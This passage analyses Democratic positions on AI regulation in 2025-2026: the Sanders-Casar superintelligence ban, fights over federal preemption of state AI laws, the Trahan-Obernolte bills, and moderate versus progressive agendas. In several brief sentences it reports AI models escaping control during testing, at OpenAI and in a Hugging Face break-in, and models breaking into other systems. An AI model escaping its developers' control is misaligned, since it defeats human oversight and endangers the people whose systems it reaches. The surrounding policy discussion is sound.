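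Two supporters of the bill have made statements that fit a very long conditional ban at least as well as a permanent one. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", Cappelletti reported. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

In practice, a permanent ban is closer to a conditional one than it sounds, because a later Congress could repeal it. But people who want superintelligence would have to assemble a majority to do that, whereas if an agency could lift the ban, opponents of superintelligence would have to keep watching the agency.

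### Secret projects and foreign ones

Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* argues that a ban would be "unilateral disarmament". It also compares outlawing superintelligence to outlawing mathematics, on the grounds that superintelligence is a growing body of knowledge rather than a single product.

The comparison with mathematics is weak for now, because anyone can do mathematics with a pencil, while a frontier training run takes thousands of chips that the government can find. The comparison will become stronger if training methods keep getting more efficient. If the computation needed for a given result halved every year, a training run that needed 25,000 chips would need about 24 ten years later. A temporary ban might end before then, but a permanent one would have to keep working, probably by monitoring ever smaller computers or slowing research into more efficient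 training. This is a serious problem, and the adjustable threshold solves only part of it.

The ban could also leave foreign developers free to continue, much as a pause on American development would. The new department would have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic ban would apply even if they reached none.

Some foreign legislators wanted bans in their own countries. The advocacy group ControlAI was working on the issue in Britain and elsewhere, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A British ban could matter more than the country's size suggests, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But it would not cover China, where an agreement would matter most.

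Three weeks before Sanders and Casar released their text, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. He praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban, saying that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### The comparison with nuclear weapons law

Sanders and Casar called their 20-year maximum sentence similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Twenty years is the maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power with a nuclear weapons program, but the Atomic Energy Act sets a minimum of 25 years for making or possessing an atomic weapon without authority.

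The comparison does show that long prison sentences for building something, even if nobody uses it, are not new. They are meant to prevent harm, because punishing someone afterward would do little to make up for it. The same reasoning applies to a machine that could take over a government.

The nuclear comparison fits much less well for telling legal work from illegal work. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5% or less, while weapons usually need about 90%. An inspector can measure a sample, so a country can license reactors while banning private bombs. AI inspectors have no equivalent test. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* pointed out that superintelligence has no clear-cut definition, and a model that helps with homework may differ from a forbidden one only in degree.

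Congress also passed the Atomic Energy Act after physicists had built a bomb and knew what building one required. The sponsors could reply that waiting for a working superintelligence would defeat the purpose, and that governments have banned weapons preemptively. In 1995, countries agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies used them widely. But those countries could describe the weapon they were banning, and its designers would know they were building one.

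An AI team could start training a model that it expected to be legal and find out months later that the model was much more capable than planned. The public would want the team to stop and call the department at once. But if the call might lead to prison and the end of their company, some people would delete the test results instead. Moran's incident reporting bill protects companies that report problems. The Sanders–Casar ban needs something similar, such as immunity for a developer who promptly reports an accidental violation and hands over the model.

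## Whether federal law should override state AI laws

By late 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier AI laws and Congress had passed none. A federal law that preempted, or overrode, state laws on the same subject could remove most of the safeguards Democrats had enacted or replace them with stronger ones, depending on what it required of companies.

### One reporting duty under three federal laws

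California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state. Suppose Congress passes one of these laws:

- **No equivalent duty.** The law bars states from regulating frontier models and requires no reports. California could no longer enforce its deadline, and a company could keep an incident to itself.
- **An equal duty.** The law bars states from regulating frontier models but makes companies report to the Commerce Department within 15 days. The government would still learn of the incident. If 15 days proved too slow, though, California could not shorten the deadline, and everyone would depend on the department to enforce it.
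- **A minimum.** The law requires a report within 15 days and lets states ask for more. California could cut its own deadline to one day, and New York could keep its 72 hours.

Lawyers use "floor" for a federal minimum and "ceiling" for a limit that states may not exceed. If Congress says nothing about state laws, courts generally let federal and state rules both apply unless a company cannot obey both or the state law obstructs the federal one.

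### The ten-year block of 2025

In May 2025, the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The clause offered no safety rules in exchange, and Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing".

On June 3, a Democratic senator, almost certainly Ed Markey of Massachusetts, told the Senate that Republicans were choosing "a sledgehammer over a scalpel". The Congressional Record prints the speech, titled *AI Civil Rights Act*, under the name of Jeff Merkley of Oregon. But the speaker says he wrote the AI Civil Rights Act, which is Markey's bill, according to *Senators Markey, Warren Urge Democratic Colleagues to Stand Firm Against Big Tech* (2025), from Markey's office.

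He warned that states might be unable to stop social media companies from showing teenage girls ads for dangerous weight-loss drugs, or to protect older patients from algorithms that wrongly deny them care. He also cited a letter that 260 state lawmakers, half from each party, had sent Congress that morning.

He promised to fight the clause by objecting that a ban on state laws didn't affect the budget. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority but excludes provisions that have no budgetary effect. To get around the objection, Senate Republicans tied the ban to federal broadband money, and the Senate's parliamentarian accepted that version.

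On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause, with only Tillis opposed. The margin overstates how many senators opposed preemption itself. Cruz, who had led the push for preemption in the Senate, voted for removal after a compromise with another Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, collapsed.

### The defense bill and Trump's order

Republicans tried again in November 2025 to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill. On November 20, Markey and Warren (2025) asked fellow Senate Democrats to oppose the whole bill if it contained such a block. They wrote that Congress should not give the industry a "multi-year holiday from state oversight".

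They also told their colleagues that Democrats had "direct control" over the outcome, which was nearly true. A defense bill normally needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans had 53 seats, so they needed at least seven Democrats. But they were asking their colleagues for a harder vote than the one in July, because senators who block a defense bill can expect opponents to attack them over soldiers' pay.

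Democrats never had to vote on the block on state AI laws. Republican leaders left it out of the defense bill, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

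An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the administration needed courts to agree with it or states to give in. Winning in court was uncertain. In 2023, the Supreme Court let California keep a ban on selling pork from pigs raised in very small pens, even though almost all of California's pork comes from other states. That ruling makes it hard to argue that a state AI law is invalid just because it affects companies elsewhere. The threat to withhold money could work faster, since a state might weaken a bill rather than risk losing the money.

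In Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, Riki Parikh, policy director of the Alliance for Secure AI, criticized the order. Parikh argued that it made no sense for Trump to make states give way so that the country could beat China while letting China buy advanced American chips. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but differing state laws could still slow American companies down even if Trump's chip policy was a mistake. Parikh also criticized Democrats for relying too often on commissions, task forces and studies.

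In March 2026, Schatz and Murphy introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal the order. Murphy's office listed four more Senate cosponsors, including the moderate Chris Coons of Delaware, and five sponsors of a House version, including Lieu, Beyer and Jacobs. Murphy said states must be able to protect families from job losses, addictive chatbots and rising utility bills. Schatz wanted Congress to "get this technology right" but said states should not suffer for acting in the meantime.

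The GUARDRAILS Act would protect state AI laws from the president, but Congress could still override them. A Democrat could therefore support the bill and also want a single national standard eventually. The bill had little chance while Trump was in office, because repealing his order would take either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### The Trahan–Obernolte draft

Obernolte had supported the ten-year block and spent months looking for a Democrat who would join him on a new preemption bill. Trahan agreed after Anthropic revealed in April 2026 how good its Mythos model was at hacking, Bullock writes. On June 4, Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Two other Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, helped release it, along with two Republicans.

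For three years, states would be unable to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development would include training a model, modifying it and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happened after release, including how people used a model, and enforce laws that apply to everyone, such as fraud laws.

In exchange, frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed outside auditors. Violating the audit rules could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would license the auditors.

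State attorneys general could help enforce the audit rules, but federal cases would take priority over theirs. If the US attorney general sued a company first, a state could not bring its own case over the same violations. If the state had already sued, its case would pause. An administration friendly to a company could file a weak case and settle it, and a court might never hear the state's claims.

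The audit rules would also protect auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had reviewed. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious injuries and would have to prove willful misconduct. Without this protection, few firms might agree to audit a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But the protection would also remove one of the best reasons for auditors to be strict, and their main remaining reason would be the risk of losing their license.

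### Which state laws would go

The federal rules would override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" these laws, though the draft itself treats that as the same as preemption. If these were the only laws affected, the draft would come close to the equal-duty example, which Bullock calls one-to-one preemption and considers a reasonable compromise.

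He doubts that courts would read the clause so narrowly. No earlier preemption law had used the phrase "specifically regulating", and courts often look at what a state law does rather than how the legislature worded it. California once banned slaughterhouses from selling meat from pigs that could not walk. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down that ban as it applied to federally inspected slaughterhouses, because a federal law already governed their operations and the ban in effect regulated those operations too. Courts could likewise strike down a state AI law presented as a rule about sales or use if companies could obey it only by changing how they trained their models.

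| State law | Likely effect of the June draft |
|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Overridden, as the sponsors intended |
| California's requirement to publish summaries of training data | Overridden, as the sponsors intended |
| Texas's ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material | Almost certainly overridden, in Bullock's view |
| Idaho's child safety law for chatbots | Uncertain, in Bullock's view |
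| General laws against fraud | Unaffected |

The line between development and use also suits some dangers better than others. If an employer uses software to decide whom to fire, a state can regulate the employer. But a model can escape while its developer is still testing it, as happened at OpenAI that July, and the draft would have barred states from regulating that stage. Protection against loss of control would therefore have depended almost entirely on federal rules.

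Bullock was more worried about future state laws. He expected states to pass stronger ones from 2027 to 2029 as the risks became harder to deny, and the draft would block them. Both the block and the audit requirement would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. He called the draft the best federal framework anyone had introduced but thought that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

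### Why the House commission rejected it

The House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft the day it came out. The commission called it unfit to be "the basis for productive dialogue" and said it did "not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and ARI all opposed the preemption clause. ARI ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to drop it. ARI's president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

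Unions and civil liberties groups had less to lose from the draft than from the 2025 block, because many of the laws they care about govern how AI is used. But under the draft, a state probably could not require a developer to test a hiring model for racial bias before selling it, and such testing might prevent more harm than regulating one employer at a time.

Lieu told reporters that he shared Trahan's urgency, but that a bill needed support from members and outside groups. He said the commission spoke only for itself and would give Jeffries its own framework by the end of the year. Bullock thought the commission's criticism was misplaced because most other federal bills at that point were much weaker. He had a point about the draft's safety rules, but a bill can have the strongest rules proposed and still override too many state laws to be worth passing.

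The dispute divided the party's moderates. Peters had helped release the draft, while Gottheimer, one of the best-known moderates in the House, and the commission's other leaders took the same side as the AFL-CIO and the ACLU. Five months earlier, in January, eleven advocacy groups had complained that the commission's leaders were too close to the industry.

The commission's decision does not clearly show that it is independent of AI companies, because the companies had reasons to like and dislike the draft. The draft would have freed them from some state laws but made the largest pay for audits. Roll Call also found little support for the draft among Republican leaders. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, favored preemption but wanted a House committee to write the bill instead.

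### A narrower override, then none

Trahan and Obernolte spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced the result, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The new version would override state laws only on the catastrophic risks the federal rules covered. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI, according to *ICYMI*, from Representative Trahan's office.

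That persuaded some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause, but it backed the July bill as the best proposal so far. *What They're Saying*, a collection of favorable reactions published by Representative Trahan's office, quotes Bullock calling the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Preemption had been his main objection, but the audits and emergency powers had also improved, so preemption may not fully explain his change of mind.

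The July bill would still have stopped states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk, according to a summary by Representative Trahan's office (2026).

Trahan released a summary of another revision on November 19, Targeted News Service reported. By early December she had dropped preemption altogether, which answered most Democratic objections but removed what Obernolte had wanted from the start.

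### The case for one national standard

Some Democrats supported preemption for their own reasons, not just to win Republican votes. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed a law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, but wrote in his signing statement that he would prefer a federal law because differing state rules would burden companies. In 2025 he supported a several-year pause on state AI laws to give Congress time to write national ones. Colorado has since replaced its law with a milder one. The change supports his view that the original went too far, but it also shows that a state can correct a flawed law without federal intervention.

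Peters wanted uniform safety standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork", according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Representative Trahan's office. Subramanyam was more concerned about time, calling the situation "a four-alarm fire", and wanted a bill that could pass the current Congress, even if it was imperfect.

Differing state laws still cost frontier developers little in 2026. A company could meet both California's and New York's reporting deadlines by sending the same report to both states within three days. Bullock found that the transparency rules in all three frontier laws were substantially the same. Costs would rise if state laws conflicted, for example if one state required companies to keep chatbot conversations for investigators and another required them to delete those conversations to protect privacy.

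Small companies have more reason than large ones to complain about differing state laws. A ten-person firm that sells a hiring tool nationwide may need lawyers to check the rules in every state, and it doesn't have billions in revenue to cover the cost. But most of those rules concern how people use AI, and the June draft would have left them in place. The draft would have given the most relief to developers large enough to manage without that relief, although a small firm that modified someone else's model would also have benefited.

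Lieu framed the choice as whether the rules should come from 17 states or from Congress. One democratic argument for Congress is that a company usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so if California makes the company change its model, people in Ohio get the changed version without having had a vote. One state's weak rules can also harm people elsewhere, since a model that escapes from a laboratory in that state can break into a hospital's computers in another.

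These effects support different kinds of federal law. To stop strict states from imposing their choices on everyone else, Congress would have to limit how strict state laws can be, whereas a national minimum standard would be enough to keep lax states from endangering everyone else. A Democrat who mainly fears loss of control of AI therefore has good reason to want a federal law but much less reason to want preemption.

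Bullock argues that complex national security work will fall to federal agencies rather than states, and that those agencies need years to build the staff and expertise for it. Illinois requires outside audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to set detailed standards for auditors, and he fears that auditors will compete for business by being lenient. These concerns are a strong reason for Congress to act, but a federal agency could gain the same expertise while state laws stayed in force.

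Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who helped release the June draft, argued that fifty different state laws would make the country fall behind China, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office. That might happen if states passed conflicting limits on training, but three similar laws about safety plans and incident reports are not much of a handicap.

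### Keeping state laws until Congress acts

The case for state laws rests heavily on Congress's record. In the June 2025 speech, the senator blamed Congress's failure to regulate technology companies for a crisis in young people's mental health and noted that states had stepped in. If the ten-year block had become law in 2025, companies would probably not have been legally required to publish a safety plan or report an escaped model.

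States can also try different approaches and learn from each other. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls them "laboratories of democracy" for AI rules. California removed outside audits from its bill in 2025, and Illinois later adopted them. The June draft then copied some of California's transparency rules almost word for word. A ten-year block on state AI laws would have left Congress without those examples.

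State laws also give Democrats bargaining power. A company that has to follow several states' rules has a reason to accept a federal safety law in return for uniformity. It loses that reason if Congress preempts state laws first. A three-year limit would restore some of the pressure as the deadline approached, but the company could then lobby Congress to renew preemption and let the audits lapse.

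Even a well-designed exchange of state laws for federal audits can leave a period with neither. The June draft did not delay its ban on state laws, but the audits could not begin until a federal agency had written rules and licensed auditors. If that took 18 months, states would lose their powers for three years in return for 18 months of federal audits. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits of AI companies, wanted Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready. That would close the gap, but states would still be unable to respond to a new danger once the override began.

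## Where moderates and progressives stood

In 2025, moderate and progressive Democrats both wanted Congress to regulate AI but disagreed about what to regulate. Moderates proposed punishing people who use AI to do harm, while leaving companies mostly free to build it. Progressives wanted to redistribute the industry's profits and give workers more power over it. In 2026, some progressives also proposed halting data center construction, and then the training of stronger models.

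These programs reflected different fears. Moderates worried most that China would overtake the United States, while progressives worried most that a few companies would grow rich and powerful by replacing workers. Moderates therefore tended to treat the companies as partners that needed some rules, while progressives treated them as opponents. Democrats also disagreed about whether to write bills that Republicans could support or to campaign against Republican inaction.

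### The moderates' plan of July 2025

Moderate House Democrats released the New Democrat Coalition's *Innovation Agenda* on July 24, 2025, just after Trump published his AI plan. They opposed "licensing and registration mandates" and strict regulation of how companies develop models. They wanted Congress to define the outcomes it hoped to prevent, support standards for transparency and testing, and add rules gradually as it learned more. Penalties would apply to harmful uses, such as fraud, deception and invasions of privacy. Developers could volunteer their models for testing before release without risking a penalty for doing so.

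This approach works well when a person does the harm. If a swindler uses a chatbot to impersonate a bank, prosecutors can charge the swindler rather than the chatbot's maker. But it works badly for an event like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a company's own test and so had no user to punish.

As an exception, the moderates would consider penalizing the development of models that "may inherently pose some form of threat", such as AGI. They did not explain who would decide that a model had reached that point or what rules would then apply. Under this exception, a moderate who came to believe in 2026 that AGI was close could support strict limits on development without abandoning the plan.

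The plan was much more concerned about foreign competition. It likened DeepSeek's advances of January 2025 to the Soviet launch of Sputnik, and called for faster permits and tax incentives so that companies could build sustainable data centers sooner. It complained that "tech bashing" had become an electoral strategy across the political spectrum. It argued that antitrust enforcement should target conduct that hurts consumers rather than a company's size, while progressives tend to object to the size itself.

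The moderates opposed any rule that would widen the largest companies' advantage over smaller competitors, so they were not simply siding with those companies. Licensing can widen that advantage because OpenAI can afford a compliance department more easily than a startup can. The federal bills of 2026 mostly addressed this objection by covering only developers with high spending or revenue.

According to Axios' *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy* (2025), Liccardo, who chaired the coalition's technology working group, called Trump's "the most anti-innovation administration in American history", citing his policies on immigration, tariffs and research. Moderates also drew a contrast with Republicans, but did so by promising to be better for innovation. Axios reported that they recognized Democrats had lost valuable allies in Silicon Valley.

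One response from the left that month, a "People's AI Action Plan" signed by more than 80 labor, civil rights and other groups, was six sentences long and offered no specific policies, according to Semafor's *Left-leaning Third Way maps counter plan to Trump’s AI agenda*. Third Way, a center-left think tank, had its own agenda for Democrats, so the party's center was ahead in writing plans.

Warner took a similar message to voters in the ad that launched his reelection campaign, Axios reported in January 2026. He talked about AI, living costs and jobs, and promised to ensure that "innovation gives everyone a fair shot". In the same article, an anonymous House Democratic staffer warned that a party that just condemned data centers risked "seeming as myopic and one-sided as Republicans are". The staffer was judging how voters would see the party, which has no bearing on whether data centers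 raise electricity bills. The criticism also fits Sanders less well than it fits politicians who only condemn data centers, because he listed the conditions under which construction could resume.

### Taxes, jobs and a public half share

Around the end of May 2026, Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* profiled five progressives openly challenging the industry: Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez, Khanna, Warren and Graham Platner, a Senate candidate in Maine. Their proposals mainly concerned money, work and data centers. Warren had just proposed taxing AI companies and data centers. Khanna wanted to hire a million Americans for public works and technical training to protect against automation. Casar, whom Axios also quoted, had his own AI tax proposal and warned that AI could enrich a few billionaires while millions lost their jobs.

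Sanders told a crowd over Memorial Day weekend that the function of AI and robotics was "to replace human labor". He also wanted to work with China on AI safety. Axios did not list a development pause or a superintelligence ban among his proposals, but he demanded both later that summer.

Ocasio-Cortez focused on data centers. At a congressional hearing, she held up jars of brown water from Morgan County, Georgia, where Meta had built a data center, and called for an investigation into how data centers affect water quality. The jars effectively showed what residents were complaining about, but they could not establish what had discolored the water.

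The most radical proposal came from Sanders, who wrote in a New York Times op-ed on June 1, 2026, that the federal government should take a 50% stake in major AI companies and hold it in a national wealth fund, Roll Call reported. He argued that the public deserved a share because companies had built AI from people's books, art and social media posts. The fund could eventually pay dividends to every American and help finance Medicare and education. Sanders compared it to funds in Norway and in Alaska, where residents receive around $1,000 a year from oil and mining revenue.

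Paying a $1,000 annual dividend to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion a year. If the public owned half of each company, the companies would have to distribute $680 billion a year in total, and any company that spent all its earnings on chips would have nothing to distribute.

Control might matter sooner than dividends. Sanders wanted the government to have voting shares and as many board members as the private owners. The president might nominate the public directors and the Senate confirm them. If decisions required a majority, the public directors could block them but couldn't impose their own. On a board with five public and five private directors, for example, a 5–5 vote would stop the company from training a risky model, but it would also defeat a proposal to bring in outside examiners.

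The plan could also work against Sanders's later call for a pause. A government that relied on AI dividends to pay for Medicare would lose money whenever development stopped, and so would voters who received checks. The president's nominees might also share his views on safety. Trump, who opposed most regulation, was interested in public stakes and said on June 5 that he would soon discuss them with AI companies.

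Democrats were more clearly divided over public ownership than over testing. In December 2025, Lieu criticized the Trump administration for "pushing government ownership and revenue sharing requirements onto tech companies". Six months later, Sanders wanted the government to own half of the largest tech companies.

### The House Democratic commission

Lieu made that criticism at the launch of the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which Jeffries announced on December 9, 2025. Lieu, Gottheimer and Foushee co-chaired it, with Zoe Lofgren of California and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrats on two committees that handle technology, as ex officio co-chairs. The commission would meet throughout 2026, help write the party's legislative agenda on AI, educate other House Democrats and hold briefings with companies, academics and civil society groups, according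 to *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by Gottheimer's office. House Democrats wanted a fuller party platform because Republicans kept trying to block state AI laws, according to *Jeffries to meet with new House Dem AI commission* (2026), an article republished by Lieu's office.

Jeffries described the task much as the moderates had that summer. He wanted American AI companies to keep thriving and Congress to stop "bad actors" from exploiting the technology, according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025). None of the leaders mentioned losing control of AI in their statements.

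Criticism began the same day. Shaw and Moore (2025) reported in *The Democrats’ New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* that Gottheimer held stock worth as much as tens of millions of dollars in technology companies that wanted to stop states from regulating AI. On January 8, 2026, the Revolving Door Project (2026), a group that investigates corporate influence on government, sent Jeffries a protest letter. Axios counted 11 signatories, but the letter lists the project and 11 other groups.

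The groups made specific complaints about the commission's leaders:

- Lieu had cautioned against regulating AI quickly and repeated the industry's argument that guardrails undermine innovation.
- Gottheimer, a former Microsoft employee, had co-sponsored a bill to loosen rules on banks' use of AI. He had also said that House Democrats were "not against federal preemption bills, if they have appropriate carve-outs".
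- Foushee had reportedly helped write the moderates' July 2025 plan.
- Lofgren had sided with Google against AI safety legislation in California and had received many donations from the technology industry.

They asked Jeffries to appoint members with pro-worker and pro-consumer records. They were concerned about jobs, security threats and harm to vulnerable users, especially children, and did not ask for a pause or a ban.

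The complaint about Gottheimer's stock is valid however he votes, because a lawmaker who helps write an industry's rules should not have a fortune that depends on them. In their other complaints, the groups in effect predicted that the commission would be lenient with AI companies, but its record in 2026 was tougher than they had feared. The co-chairs rejected Trahan's draft in June, partly because unions and civil liberties groups opposed it, and Lieu introduced his kill switch bill in July.

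Pressure from inside the party may have contributed. In March, the four co-chairs of the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026), including the progressive Mark Pocan, urged the commission to oppose preemption and "light-touch regulation" and to include union representatives on its panels. Their main demand was that workers be able to form unions and bargain over how employers use AI, which neither model testing nor a kill switch would accomplish.

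In December 2025 Lieu said federal rules could displace state laws once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". By November 2026 he would reject any bill that stopped states from going further, Broadband Breakfast reported.

In June, Lieu had promised that the commission would give Jeffries a framework by the end of the year. On December 1, he said he would release a bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the year ended (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). He told the industry, "You're gonna get regulated." The bill would set a federal minimum that states could strengthen.

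Lieu's model was HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law. He wanted Congress to set broad principles and let agencies fill in the details and update them as the technology changed. HIPAA lets states protect patients' privacy more strictly, but this approach can be slow. Most hospitals and insurers did not have to comply with HIPAA's main privacy rule until April 2003, almost seven years after Congress passed the law. Leaving the details to agencies would also give the Trump administration a great deal of influence over the rules.

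### Twelve politicians' positions

The table covers positions through December 8, 2026. An entry of "no stated position" does not imply opposition.

| Politician | Safeguards | Kill switch | Data center pause | Development pause | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | For federal approval before release (Mar. 2026) | No stated position | For (Dec. 2025) | For (Aug. 2026) | For (Sept. 2026) |
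| Casar | For federal approval before release (Sept. 2026) | No stated position | No stated position | For (Sept. 2026) | For (Sept. 2026) |
| Ocasio-Cortez | For federal approval before release (Mar. 2026) | No stated position | Undecided at first; for (Mar. 2026) | For, as a backer of the Sanders–Casar bill (Nov. 2026) | For, as a backer of the same bill (Nov. 2026) |
| Khanna | For inspections and safety standards agreed with China (Sept. 2026) | No stated position | Stopped short of one (May 2026); for one in three states (Aug. 2026) | No stated position when asked (Aug. 2026) | No stated position |
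| Murphy | For regulation (2025) and for protecting state laws (Mar. 2026) | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position when asked (Aug. 2026) | No stated position |
| Slotkin | For limits on military AI (Mar. 2026) and an oversight agency (Dec. 2026) | No stated position | For (Dec. 2026) | For (Dec. 2026) | No stated position |
| Lieu | For testing and disclosure (Dec. 2026) | For (July 2026) | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position |
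| Kelly | For testing (Sept. 2025) and examiners inside companies (Nov. 2026) | No stated position | Against data centers where communities object (Aug. 2026) | No stated position | No stated position |
| Schiff | For monitors inside companies (Sept. 2026) and licenses (Dec. 2026) | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position |
| Warner | For testing by the NSA (July 2026) | No stated position | Against (Mar. 2026) | No stated position | No stated position |
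| Moore | For holding companies responsible for dangerous releases (Sept. 2026) | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position |
| Newsom | Signed SB 53 (Sept. 2025) | Vetoed a bill that included one, mainly for other reasons (Sept. 2024) | No stated position | No stated position when asked (Aug. 2026) | No stated position |

All twelve politicians supported some kind of safeguard, so by late 2026 the party was no longer divided over whether to regulate AI. Only Lieu had clearly endorsed a kill switch. The others' silence probably reflects inattention rather than opposition, since a politician who would outlaw a dangerous system has little reason to object to switching one off.

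The sharpest disagreement was over whether the government should stop companies from training a stronger model before anyone has evidence that it is dangerous. Sanders, Casar, Ocasio-Cortez and Slotkin would stop them. Schiff's licensing bill and Warner's testing bill would let companies train the model and involve the government only before its release.

### Politicians who do not fit the two wings

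Lieu, a self-described progressive, wrote a kill switch bill that would not restrict AI development, an approach moderates generally preferred. On state laws, he ended up closer to the unions and advocacy groups. On November 18, 2026, House Democrats elected him caucus chair by acclamation, the fourth-ranking post in the party's House leadership. Progressive members evidently still found him acceptable after the January protest.

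Two moderates, Beyer and Jacobs, helped write one of the toughest safeguards bills, the SAFE AI Act, and released its outline with a Republican. Both had been vice chairs of an earlier moderate working group on AI, according to the New Democrat Coalition's *New Dem Artificial Intelligence Working Group Endorses Legislation*. The coalition's July 2025 plan had opposed strict regulation of model development, but the growth limits in the draft of Beyer and Jacobs's bill would impose it.

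Slotkin went further than any other moderate in the table when she called for a development pause in December 2026. She argued that the United States must stay ahead of China, which moderates had usually given as a reason not to slow down, but she combined the pause with a halt to chip sales. John Fetterman drew the opposite conclusion, warning that "China wins" when New York limited permits for large data centers in July (Bennett, 2026, *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground*). They disagreed partly about means, because Slotkin believed that Washington could slow China directly.

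Khanna changed his position on data centers in 2026 without changing his position on AI development. In May he called data centers largely "extractive" but would not support a moratorium. By August he wanted a moratorium in three presidential battleground states, where he thought companies had forced data centers on communities. That reasoning could apply equally to Virginia, which has far more data centers but was not on his list. His new position would still have let companies build in other states and train any AI model.

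Murphy criticized the AI companies as harshly as Sanders did, but he also wanted the United States to reach advanced AI before China, which is hard to reconcile with a long halt. His office answered Axios's August question only by pointing to his 2025 essay, so he had not publicly taken a side on a development pause. His criticism of the industry does not mean he supported one, because a person can distrust the companies and want strict rules, high taxes and strong unions while still wanting them to keep building.

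### Bipartisan bills and contrasts with Republicans

Both wings sometimes worked with Republicans. Lieu and Trahan had Republican partners for their bills, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, worked with Thune, the Republican Senate leader, on a narrow plan to require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them, according to Basu's *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026). Sanders agreed with Trump on public stakes in AI companies, although Trump had not endorsed a 50% share.

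The contrast with Republicans sharpened in September 2026, as industry leaders called for a slowdown and the House prepared to leave Washington. A group of 107 House Democrats, about half the caucus, asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026). Trahan and Beyer led a separate bipartisan appeal (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Former President Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority. Basu found that Democrats were uniting around the view that AI was urgent but did not agree on what to do.

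A demand for votes can unite a party because members do not have to agree on the bill. A Sanders supporter could have joined in the hope of voting for a pause, and a moderate in the hope of voting for testing. After the election, Democrats planned a large number of bills on AI and data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported on November 20 that Senate Democrats were still debating how to put guardrails in place quickly. In September, Ruben Gallego of Arizona had proposed a bipartisan committee that could compel companies to testify. The committee would help senators investigate, but it would also postpone the choice between rules and a pause.

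By December, Slotkin, a moderate, was blaming Republicans for failing to restrain AI companies. "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing," she told Popli. Liccardo had attacked them the year before for failing to support innovation.

### Wes Moore and the other possible candidates

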